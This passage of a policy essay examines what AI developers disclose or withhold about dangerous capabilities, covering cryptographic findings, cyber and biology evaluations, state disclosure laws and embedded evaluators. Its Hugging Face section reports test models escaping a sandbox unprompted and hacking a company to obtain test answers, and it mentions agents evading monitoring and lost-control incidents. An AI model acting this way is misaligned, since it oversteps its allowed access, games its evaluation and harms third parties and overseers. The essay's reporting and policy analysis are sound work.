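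HAWK's designers withdrew it from NIST's competition. Wetmore (2026) argues in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* that the evaluation process worked as it should. He writes for Entrust, a security company with an interest in reassuring customers about new codes, but he is right in this case, because a few weeks of restricted sharing followed by open publication kept a weak scheme from becoming a standard.

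On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which protects information with a geometry problem, roughly that of finding particular points in a regular grid with hundreds of dimensions. This case was more delicate because two US standards for post-quantum cryptography rely on lattices. Organisations worldwide are switching to these standards, which are designed to resist attacks by future quantum computers.

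The main paper describes a new quantum attack on some of the problems behind these standards. Anthropic shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, two weeks before publication. Otto (2026) says in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the company had tested the attack and concluded that it could not become a real-world threat. Anthropic published the paper so that outsiders could check the work.

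Some of the cryptographers who saw the drafts belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 people from universities and industry. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published the same day as the papers, CIRG agreed that the attack does not threaten the standards now, because it would need far more computation than older attacks that are already impractical. Breaking even the smallest versions of the standards with this attack would take well over 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations (a 302-digit number).

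An attack can be a real mathematical advance and still be useless in practice, because its advantage may only appear for very large problems. If *n* measures the size of one component of the code, and the number of components stays fixed, the new attack's running time grows like

$$n^{O(\log n)}$$

This eventually grows much more slowly than an exponential such as 2<sup>*n*</sup>, but the *O* omits a constant, which can be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old attack takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps and a new one takes *n* to the power 16 log<sub>2</sub> *n*.

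| Size *n* | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2<sup>256</sup> steps | 2<sup>1024</sup> steps |
| 1,024 | 2<sup>1024</sup> steps | 2<sup>1600</sup> steps |
| 4,096 | 2<sup>4096</sup> steps | 2<sup>2304</sup> steps |

The new attack does better only in the bottom row. The real standards keep *n* at 256 and add components to increase security, so they never reach the sizes where this kind of speed-up would help most.

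CIRG expected someone to improve the attack soon, but could not say whether the improvements would matter in practice. It advised people to continue switching to the new standards, because a much smaller quantum computer would be enough to break the older codes. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, written for the security company Trail of Bits, Ryan (2026) also concluded that the standards were not broken. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the research and remained confident in the standards.

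Anthropic also disclosed that it had failed to find a better way to attack mainstream lattice codes with ordinary computers, or a better quantum attack on lattice codes with less internal structure. CIRG treated this, along with the papers' other results, as meaningful evidence that the less structured codes are secure. Failed attacks are worth publishing because they help defenders decide what to rely on, while attackers mostly learn where not to look.

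### The findings about encryption now in use

At the same time, AI companies were keeping other cryptographic findings secret. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how news of the findings came out over a confusing week.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 November | The Guardian reports that AI companies are holding important findings about cryptography |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes its lattice papers |
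| 2 December | US officials reveal that AI companies have disclosed weaknesses in codes now in use |
| 3 December | NIST says it is confident in the post-quantum standards |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that they found the weaknesses |

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, issued the official warning. NSA (2026) told operators of classified and military networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum codes, citing the existing worry about quantum computers and recent discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government. It did not name the companies or the affected codes. In a joint statement with two other federal offices the same day, it said the discoveries did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat".

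Eight technology companies backed the advice that night in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which didn't mention any discoveries. According to a news report quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), British officials confirmed that there was an undisclosed finding, but they too said there was no immediate threat.

Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) explained that the two companies held the findings. Researchers at each company, working independently, had been testing unreleased models when they discovered that some of the codes securing internet traffic are flawed. These weaknesses come from the mathematics of the codes, so they are as old as the codes themselves. They do not affect the post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. Both companies had reported the weaknesses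 to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

The companies withheld the methods, the exact dates of discovery and the names of the affected codes. They also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and began strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping people develop such attacks. They looked for weaknesses because finding one early gives defenders time to act. They added that American companies are not the only ones doing this research.

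This was restricted sharing with a public warning. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of internet traffic, had been briefed as well as the government. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that it was "a big deal" and that he couldn't yet give all the details. Shostack (2026) points out in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* that Prince later softened this and advised following the NSA's guidelines.

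A public warning was hard to avoid, because almost every organisation with a computer uses the affected kind of cryptography and nobody could brief them all privately. These organisations also had reason to hurry, because the NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, and new encryption doesn't protect messages that have already been copied. Substations don't have an equivalent problem, since a wall built a year later is just as effective once it is up.

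The secrecy about which codes were affected began to weaken within hours. On 2 December Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, compared the NSA's wording with its usual recommendations and inferred which family of codes was probably weaker than people had believed. He maintains a widely used cryptography library, so many people took his guess seriously, but it may be wrong. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the guidance doesn't say anyone has broken the codes it tells operators to remove, and that national security systems weren't allowed to use them anyway.

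An expert attacker could read the guidance as closely as Valsorda did and get a good idea of where to look. The manager of a small company's website probably could not, and had to choose between a frightening post from Prince and an official statement that there was no immediate threat. Naming the affected codes would have helped that manager more, but it would also have confirmed what every rival research team could only guess. That is a real drawback if OpenAI could solve a famous mathematical problem within days of hearing a rumour about it.

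In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) thinks officials got this badly wrong. He says the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy, most academic cryptographers have said nothing, and NIST's statement doesn't seem to address the private findings. He worries that organisations will rush to replace their encryption without enough testing and accidentally take down important systems.

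He also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses, which would have been useful for spying. Outsiders can't answer that. He relays a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed rules for any future work, including security clearances and a "first look" at findings. If the report is accurate, the developers will have much less say over what happens to the next discovery, and the NSA, which has a reason to keep some weaknesses open, will have more. Clearances would also limit who can help, and FERC's officials resisted classifying their 2013 study for the same reason.

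There are already signs that defenders are responding. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what the weaknesses are, have brought forward their own switch to post-quantum codes by several years and plan to finish in the first half of 2027. A presidential order from June gave federal agencies until 2030 or 2031 to move their most important systems and until 2035 to finish. The companies' choice of a much earlier date is more informative than either of the statements about how serious the threat is. NIST says it is urgent to reconsider how long the older codes will last.

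The warnings also worried investors. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies, which depend on encryption, fell sharply that week, according to Caputo and colleagues. None of the companies or agencies has reported an attack that uses the weaknesses, but a spy agency using them to read messages would try to avoid detection.

### A success rate and a price

On 1 December the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attacks, and this one imitates a well-secured company with no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run that finished. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never succeeded.

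The institute openly published both the result and the conditions that made the test easier. The models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than they should have had. Without these details, readers could mistake $168 for the cost of breaking into a real company. The institute's earlier ranges also had no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

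A perfect record is also hard to interpret without the number of runs behind it. If a model succeeds with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is

$$p^n$$

A model with a true success rate of 37% would succeed in three out of three attempts about 5% of the time. A model would need a true rate of 74% to have the same chance of succeeding in ten out of ten. Runs that stop early also count, as failures, because a model that gets stuck hasn't broken in. For Mythos Preview, the institute reported that the model had succeeded in three of its ten attempts, which lets readers judge the uncertainty.

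Publishing these figures gave attackers very little. The figures describe no method, the network isn't real, and the version of the model that the institute tested, with its safeguards off, isn't on sale. The report might still encourage someone to try to get around the safeguards on the public version, but OpenAI had already advertised the models as its most capable.

The test also gave the public an outside check on OpenAI's rating. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", a level in its safety rules for models that can attack many well-protected real systems without human help. It said it had expanded its testing of the model's safeguards and its security controls to suit a release at that level. The institute says its result supports the Critical rating for both models.

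The private evaluator Irregular published more detailed scores in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which gives success rates on tasks that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The improvement is large, and the bottom row is as useful as the others because it shows a limit. But both models did better on the hard tasks than on the medium ones, which suggests the difficulty labels are rough or there were too few tasks at each level. A developer that published only "a large improvement on hard tasks" would have hidden this problem. Defenders can use the scores to decide how urgently to act, though the scores are too new for anyone to know whether defenders have done so.

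### Biology

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues tested uplift with real laboratory work. They asked 153 novices to carry out biology tasks that require some of the same skills as more dangerous work. About half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The difference was not significant, but with only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of the individual tasks and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have reduced a novice's chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them.

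They published the design and the numbers. This was a good decision because the tasks were safe stand-ins and the result helps people judge how worried to be. The main weakness is that the models date from mid-2025, and AI has improved a lot since then.

Anthropic had reported a much larger effect in its system card for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In a trial where people wrote plans for obtaining a biological weapon, those with the model scored 63% on average, and those with only the internet scored 25%. Both results may be right, because writing a convincing plan doesn't require manual skill or laboratory practice. A reader who saw only one of them could greatly overestimate or underestimate the risk. Anthropic published the average scores but withheld the plans and the marking scheme, which could have served as a guide.

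Developers' more recent statements often focus on whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached the lower of two thresholds, for help with existing weapons. In November, the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, for help with new kinds of weapon. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that tests for these thresholds would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

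In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI said it had applied its stricter biological safeguards as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. That was probably sensible, but it tells the public only which safeguards are in place, and the public also needs to know how much the model helps. Two developers could both announce that a model had crossed a threshold, even if one model raised a novice's chances of causing severe harm by a tenth and the other tripled them.

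Both companies have published their conclusions openly but withheld the dangerous material behind them, such as test questions and the models' correct answers, or restricted who could see it. The case for keeping those answers secret is strong, but it doesn't extend to the number of participants in a trial, the size of the effect or the uncertainty around it. Hong and colleagues published all three without giving dangerous instructions.

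It is hard to tell whether any of this has affected attackers. A novice who tries to make a weapon and fails may go unnoticed, as may one who reads a system card and decides not to try.

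## Who can check what AI developers withhold

A researcher who wants a restricted grid study can apply to FERC, appeal a refusal and then go to court. Nobody outside an AI company has a similar right to see its unpublished test results. Outsiders rely on new disclosure laws, on officials who can demand records during an investigation, and on evaluators whom a few companies have agreed to let in. These reveal some withheld information, but developers still make most of the decisions about what to keep secret.

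### What developers have to publish or report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train very large models. These companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable chance that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model evading control.

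When the company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can do this in a system card.

This is an improvement on 2025, when publication was voluntary. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* criticized Google for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results, and OpenAI for releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card. A large developer that did this now with a model covered by SB 53 could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of its annual revenue, so embarrassment may be the stronger deterrent.

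The company sends other documents only to the state. It regularly sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

New York's RAISE Act is very similar to California's law. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' requirements for published frameworks and reports as identical. New York's law still differs from California's in some useful ways. Under its text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend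 the general business law* (2026), developers have to report incidents within 72 hours, repeat violations can cost $3 million, and a new state office can add reporting requirements without waiting for the legislature.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a developer to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. Under the act's timetable, the European Commission could enforce the legal duties that the code covers from August 2026. Signatories report to the Commission's AI Office on each of their most capable models before putting it on the market, and publish a summary of the report if the public needs one to assess or reduce the risk.

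| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | Voluntary, backed by a binding law |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Grounds for cutting published text | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same | Keeping safeguards effective, protecting sensitive commercial information |
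| Duty to explain the cuts | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | The same | None |
| How long the developer keeps the full record | Five years | Five years | At least ten years |
| Does a regulator automatically get the full version? | No | No | Yes, unless national security law prevents it |

The most important difference is in the bottom row. In Europe, an official can compare the public summary with the full report and ask why something is missing. In California, the developer keeps the full version, and the state would normally need to open an investigation to see it.

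### Redactions and summaries

Companies also choose which documents to mark as CEII, but when someone requests a document, FERC's coordinator decides whether the label is right. SB 53 has no equivalent step. A developer decides for itself whether a redaction is necessary, and the reader gets only a description of what kind of material is missing and why.

The permitted grounds for withholding information are also broader than the CEII definition, which covers only information that could help someone plan an attack. An AI developer can remove a passage because it contains a trade secret, even if it would be no use to a criminal. That is reasonable when the secret is a training method. But a company might also argue that a result showing that a safeguard doesn't work is a trade secret, and removing that would be much less reasonable.

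SB 53 requires only summaries, so a developer may not need to redact anything. If a company summarizes a 50-page assessment in two paragraphs and leaves out the worst result, it has arguably not redacted that result, so it doesn't have to explain the omission. The law does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

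Public-records requests won't give outsiders the missing information. Both states exempt incident reports and assessments of internal use from disclosure, and California also exempts reports from whistleblowers. In Europe, the AI Act requires officials to keep confidential information secret, and the EU's general law on access to documents has exceptions for commercial interests and public security.

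From 2027, California's emergency office will publish an annual report with anonymised, combined details of the incidents it has reviewed. New York's first report is due in 2028. Readers may learn how many incidents happened but not which companies were responsible, much as NERC used to publish penalties without naming the violators.

California's rules for sharing among officials expressly allow the state to pass incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but they don't mention the summaries about internal use. New York's law covers the summaries as well as incident reports. If an assessment showed that an unreleased model could attack essential systems, federal security agencies would be the obvious ones to tell.

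### The threat of federal preemption

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. As of late November 2026, no federal statute overrode it, but Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists several attempts to override state AI laws by other means. In December 2025, an executive order told the US attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement arguing that federal rules already override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict.

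Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither a president nor an agency can abolish a state law this way. He is probably right, since an order to bring lawsuits is not a court ruling. But Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on challenges from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The lawsuits may not have been the reason, but they probably made the stronger law harder to keep.

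Congress is the more serious threat to the state laws. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan proposal that would require large developers to disclose catastrophic risks and bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California and New York laws.

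In November, Trahan proposed letting a state law stand if it is more protective than the federal one, and Democrats take control of the House in January. The proposal would probably save much of SB 53, but "more protective" could be hard to judge. For example, a federal law might cover more kinds of incident than New York's but give developers longer to report them, such as a month.

### The Hugging Face breach

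On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Law and AI, sets out what was known that month. OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model could exploit software flaws. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests and put the models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. Apparently without being told to, the models used a previously unknown flaw to get out, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers.

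Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report this event under SB 53, or under the New York and Illinois laws that use the same definition of a critical safety incident, even though it sounds like the kind of event an AI incident law is meant to cover.

The definition has four categories, and three of them require actual harm. A stolen or altered model, or a loss of control, counts only if somebody is injured or killed. The third category covers harm from a catastrophe that has already happened. The breach injured nobody, so it could qualify only under the fourth category, for models that deceive their developer, which has three conditions that must all be met.

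| Condition | Did the breach meet it? |
|---|---|
| The model used deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Unclear. The agents bypassed restrictions and took the answers, but public accounts didn't show whether they tried to hide it |
| This happened outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour | Arguably yes. OpenAI was testing hacking inside a sandbox and hadn't planned an attack on a real company |
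| It demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk | Hardest to establish, because the financial damage was limited |

Arnold and Llerena may be too generous to OpenAI on the last condition. SB 53 lists an unsupervised cyberattack as one of the routes to catastrophe, and the agents carried one out. Even so, officials would need a detailed account of the breach to decide whether the models had been deceptive, and under the definition they may not get that account unless the company first decides that they had.

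Even a mandatory report would contain very little. SB 53 requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether internal use of a model was involved. Arnold and Llerena want to know how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, whether earlier incidents should have alerted it, and how quickly it told Hugging Face. A company could comply with the law without answering any of these questions.

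The European code applies more clearly to the breach. It lists cyberattacks involving a model among the serious incidents to report and gives companies five days to file the first report. A company could still dispute whether the damage was serious enough to count.

The encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found are another example. Finding a flaw in a widely used code is not obviously a critical safety incident under SB 53, because it can happen without anyone being hurt or deceived. The companies told the US government anyway, but a developer that kept such a finding to itself might not be breaking California's incident rules.

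Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, regards the gap as a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI also wants to strengthen the law, and in August it asked the state to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

Arnold and Llerena would require reports of any event likely to change the government's understanding of the risk, whether or not anyone was hurt. They would also give officials the power to investigate, and would let companies send fuller reports later so that staff can deal with the emergency first. Including near misses seems right, since they are useful mainly because nobody has been hurt yet. But a broad duty could overwhelm a small state office with minor reports. FERC's experience of receiving 7,000 protected documents a year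 suggests that officials may never read most of them.

### More than 80 incidents

California eventually learned more by using general investigative powers. In September the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into OpenAI and then issued a subpoena. On 16 November he sued the company, accusing it of misleading the public and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

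According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state's complaint alleges that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27.

If those figures are right, the public knew of at most a third of the incidents. The figures are allegations, and the missing incidents may be trivial, or OpenAI may have been counting differently in public. But outsiders could not find out that the published list was incomplete until someone with legal powers asked. A voluntary list of accidents is therefore poor evidence of how often they happen, though it is useful evidence that they do.

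OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single out one company over a problem every major laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He called the company's response to the breach "extensive and transparent" and pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports it had published. His point about the reports is fair, because OpenAI published much more after the breach than SB 53 would have required, and companies that disclose nothing are harder to sue.

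Arnold and Llerena worry that voluntary disclosure draws scrutiny to the companies that disclose rather than to those that don't. If every candid report becomes evidence in a lawsuit, a company's lawyers will advise it to write fewer. A clear duty to disclose that applies to all large developers would weaken the incentive to stay silent, because silence would also be a violation.

The case relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. These laws are broad and predate modern AI, and they let a court order a company to change its practices. But they work slowly, and an attorney general has to suspect something before using them.

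An employee could supply that suspicion. SB 53 forbids developers to punish staff who tell the authorities about a serious danger or a violation, but it covers only staff whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer outside this group who comes across a hidden test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

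### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can look at a company's secrets before anything has gone wrong. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

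OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations work within agreed scopes and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The right to publish without a veto is the most valuable part of both arrangements. A company can remove a dangerous detail but can't suppress an embarrassing conclusion, at least if "narrow" and "confidential" keep their ordinary meanings. METR has already published unflattering findings. Its October report, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, described several ways an agent could avoid OpenAI's monitoring and disclosed that the company had not been monitoring one important kind of training run when the tests began.

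Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners slightly overstates METR's independence. A bank examiner works for the government and has legal powers, and the bank can't end the examination. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. An evaluator who wants to be invited back has some reason to soften its criticism, even if its contract promises independence.

An agreed scope also limits what evaluators can find. If a company asks one group to study its monitoring and another to study deception, no one may be assigned to look for a serious weakness in its biological safeguards. Redactions pose a similar problem because neither company has announced an outside referee for disputes about them.

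These arrangements are still closer to the grid's system of restricted sharing than the disclosure laws are, because someone outside the company sees the original evidence. But researchers can take part only if an AI company chooses them.

### How secrecy can serve the developer

So far the main reason for withholding has been safety, but a company may have other reasons. Ezell and Bucknall's *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* draws on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to identify four ways firms can keep people from understanding a risk. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

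| Practice | What the firm influences | How it might look in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Information generation | Which research happens, and how | The developer never runs a test that might delay a release |
| Information visibility | Who sees the results | It describes the reassuring tests and leaves out the others |
| Perceived credibility | How far people trust the evidence | It funds friendly experts to criticise an outside study |
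| Information acknowledgment | Whether anyone officially recognises the risk | It avoids deciding what score would count as dangerous |

Disclosure laws mainly let outsiders see information about risks that companies already have. They do much less to make companies produce that information, and could even discourage it. SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment" of the risk from internal use, so a company that does fewer assessments has less to report. The duty to follow a published framework limits this problem, but each company writes its own framework. This is why Arnold and Llerena recommend minimum requirements for risk assessments.

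Ezell and Bucknall discuss seven groups of remedies. Some would increase disclosure, for example by limiting confidentiality or protecting people who report risks. Others would produce more information, by moving risk assessment outside the company or making experiments compulsory. They also consider expanding legal privileges, which would presumably let a company investigate a problem without handing its findings to opponents in court. Outsiders would see less so that companies would investigate more, which might be worthwhile where nobody would otherwise investigate.

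The history of other industries shows that companies can behave this way and have reasons to, but not that a particular AI developer is doing so, because a safety-conscious company and a cynical one might both refuse to publish the same result.

### Reports that don't support their conclusions

A developer can also publish a lot and leave out the reasoning a reader needs to check its claims. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) found that reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually didn't explain why their results would show that a model was safe.

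For example, OpenAI reported four tests of o3's biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model did well on the first, and on the others it matched or substantially beat human experts. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that o3 was only "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create a known biological threat. OpenAI may have been right, since answering questions is easier than laboratory work. But it didn't explain how it reached that conclusion from the scores, or what scores would have led to a different one.

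The other companies had similar gaps. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing the model to people. Anthropic listed thresholds for many of its tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant. For one set of three simulated networks, it reported only that Claude Opus 4 generally did better than an earlier model, which had already passed two of them.

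Stein-Perlman also complains that companies elicited their models' abilities poorly, which makes a model look safer than it is. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%. The score of Google DeepMind's model on a test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company allowed it several attempts.

Simple arithmetic shows why attempts matter so much. If a model succeeds with probability *p* each time, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in *n* attempts is

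$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

A model that succeeds 15% of the time would succeed at least once in eight attempts 73% of the time. An attacker who can tell which attempt worked cares about the 73%. A report that gives only the 15%, without the number of attempts, could badly mislead a reader even though its numbers are correct.

Stein-Perlman admits that he cherry-picked his examples of poor elicitation because companies published too little for a systematic study, so the examples can't show how common the problem was. His point about missing explanations is stronger, since anyone can check it by reading the reports. One commenter defended high thresholds because test scores exaggerate how useful a model is in real life. That is a decent argument for setting a threshold high, but it doesn't justify keeping the reasoning secret, since explaining what a score means rarely helps an attacker.

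No company replied in the comments under the post, but practice has since improved in some respects. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI and Anthropic did not rely on arguing that the model was too weak to help with a biological weapon, so readers have to judge whether the safeguards work. That is harder to check from outside, because a detailed account of how a safeguard fails could help someone get around it. For hacking, the UK's AI Security Institute and Irregular now publish their own results, so the public no longer depends entirely on the developer's tests.

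SB 53 also gives some legal force to promises about evaluation reports, because a large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one for loss of control. The Midas Project can't sue OpenAI under SB 53, because only the attorney general can seek the penalty.

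## What AI developers should withhold, item by item

A large AI developer in California decides for itself what to leave out of an evaluation report. The parts of a report differ as much as the layers of a grid study. One page may give a score out of 40 and the next may contain a working attack on somebody's software, so a developer that applies one rule to the whole report will either publish the attack or withhold the score.

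Whether to withhold an item usually depends on how much it would help an attacker who already has everything else that is public (much as in RAND's filters for maps), and on who could use it to prevent harm. The answers in the table seem reasonable for most models. The 90-day limits come from the software industry's rule for reporting flaws, and nobody has tested them on AI findings.

| Part of the report | What an attacker gains | What to publish | Who gets it in full | When to release or review the rest |
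|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model crossed a danger threshold | Little, though rivals learn what is possible | The fact itself | Everyone, with government and affected defenders first | On the model's release, or after 90 days if sooner |
| Threshold and decision rule | Almost nothing | All of it, before the test | Everyone | Nothing to withhold |
| Overall scores and human baselines | Some help in choosing a model | Totals, with their uncertainty | Outside reviewers see the step-by-step breakdown | Yearly review |
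| Results before and after safeguards | An idea of what a bypass is worth | Both totals | Outside reviewers | Yearly review |
| Test design and elicitation | Sometimes a way to make a public model more dangerous | Format, attempts, tools and effort | Other evaluators, under an agreement | When the method is common knowledge or stops working |
| Test questions | Hints about which problems matter | One redacted example | Other evaluators, under an agreement | When the test retires, unless the questions are hazardous |
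| Successful model outputs | The harmful thing itself | A general description | A few vetted specialists | After repair for software, perhaps never for biology |
| Unrepaired flaws in other people's systems | A way into real systems | Number and severity | The system's owner | After a patch, or 90 days, with rare extensions |
| Known weaknesses in safeguards | Whatever the safeguards were blocking | That testers got through, and how long it took | Outside reviewers and developers with the same weakness | After a fix |

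### Thresholds and scores

The decision rule is the easiest part to publish. It states which results would make the developer treat a model as dangerous. If the developer publishes it before the test, there is no result to leak, so even Boyd would have little reason to object. Regulators and outside scientists need it to tell whether the developer changed the rule after seeing the results.

The most detailed proposal for this part of a report is STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria, which they revised after hearing from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a company could get full marks for clearly describing a bad test or a dangerous model.

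STREAM asks developers to say which scores would be strong evidence that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether they chose those scores in advance. In one invented example, a company registers its threshold with a third party. A score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would rule out the model giving expert-level help with laboratory problems, while a higher score would only call for more tests.

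Developers should also say what evidence would have changed their overall conclusion, how the model might improve over the next three to six months, whether there were notable disagreements about the results, and how much time the safety team had to consider the results before release. None of this helps anyone build a weapon, though the last item could embarrass a company that gave its team too little time.

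STREAM recommends reporting a suitable summary of the scores, such as the average or the best result, with the statistical uncertainty and the number of runs. It also recommends reporting how many people took the test for comparison, their qualifications, their resources and how much time they had. Policymakers can't interpret a score such as 60% without these details.

A table of scores helps an attacker choose between models, and Boyd would add that an official score is a kind of endorsement. Neither effect matters much for an overall score, because public models are cheap and easy to try. A breakdown by step is more sensitive. It is more like a ranked list of substations, because it could show a novice which parts of the work to trust the model with. Developers should publish the total and show the breakdown only to reviewers.

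The three positions differ most on whom to tell when an unreleased model has crossed a threshold. Donohue's argument supports telling the public, because public pressure might make the company more careful. Boyd's argument and Ding's model of racing laboratories support a private warning. A sensible compromise is to tell the government and affected defenders immediately, and the public when the model is released or after 90 days, whichever is sooner. Without the time limit, a company could use a dangerous model internally for a year while the people at risk knew nothing.

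### Before and after safeguards

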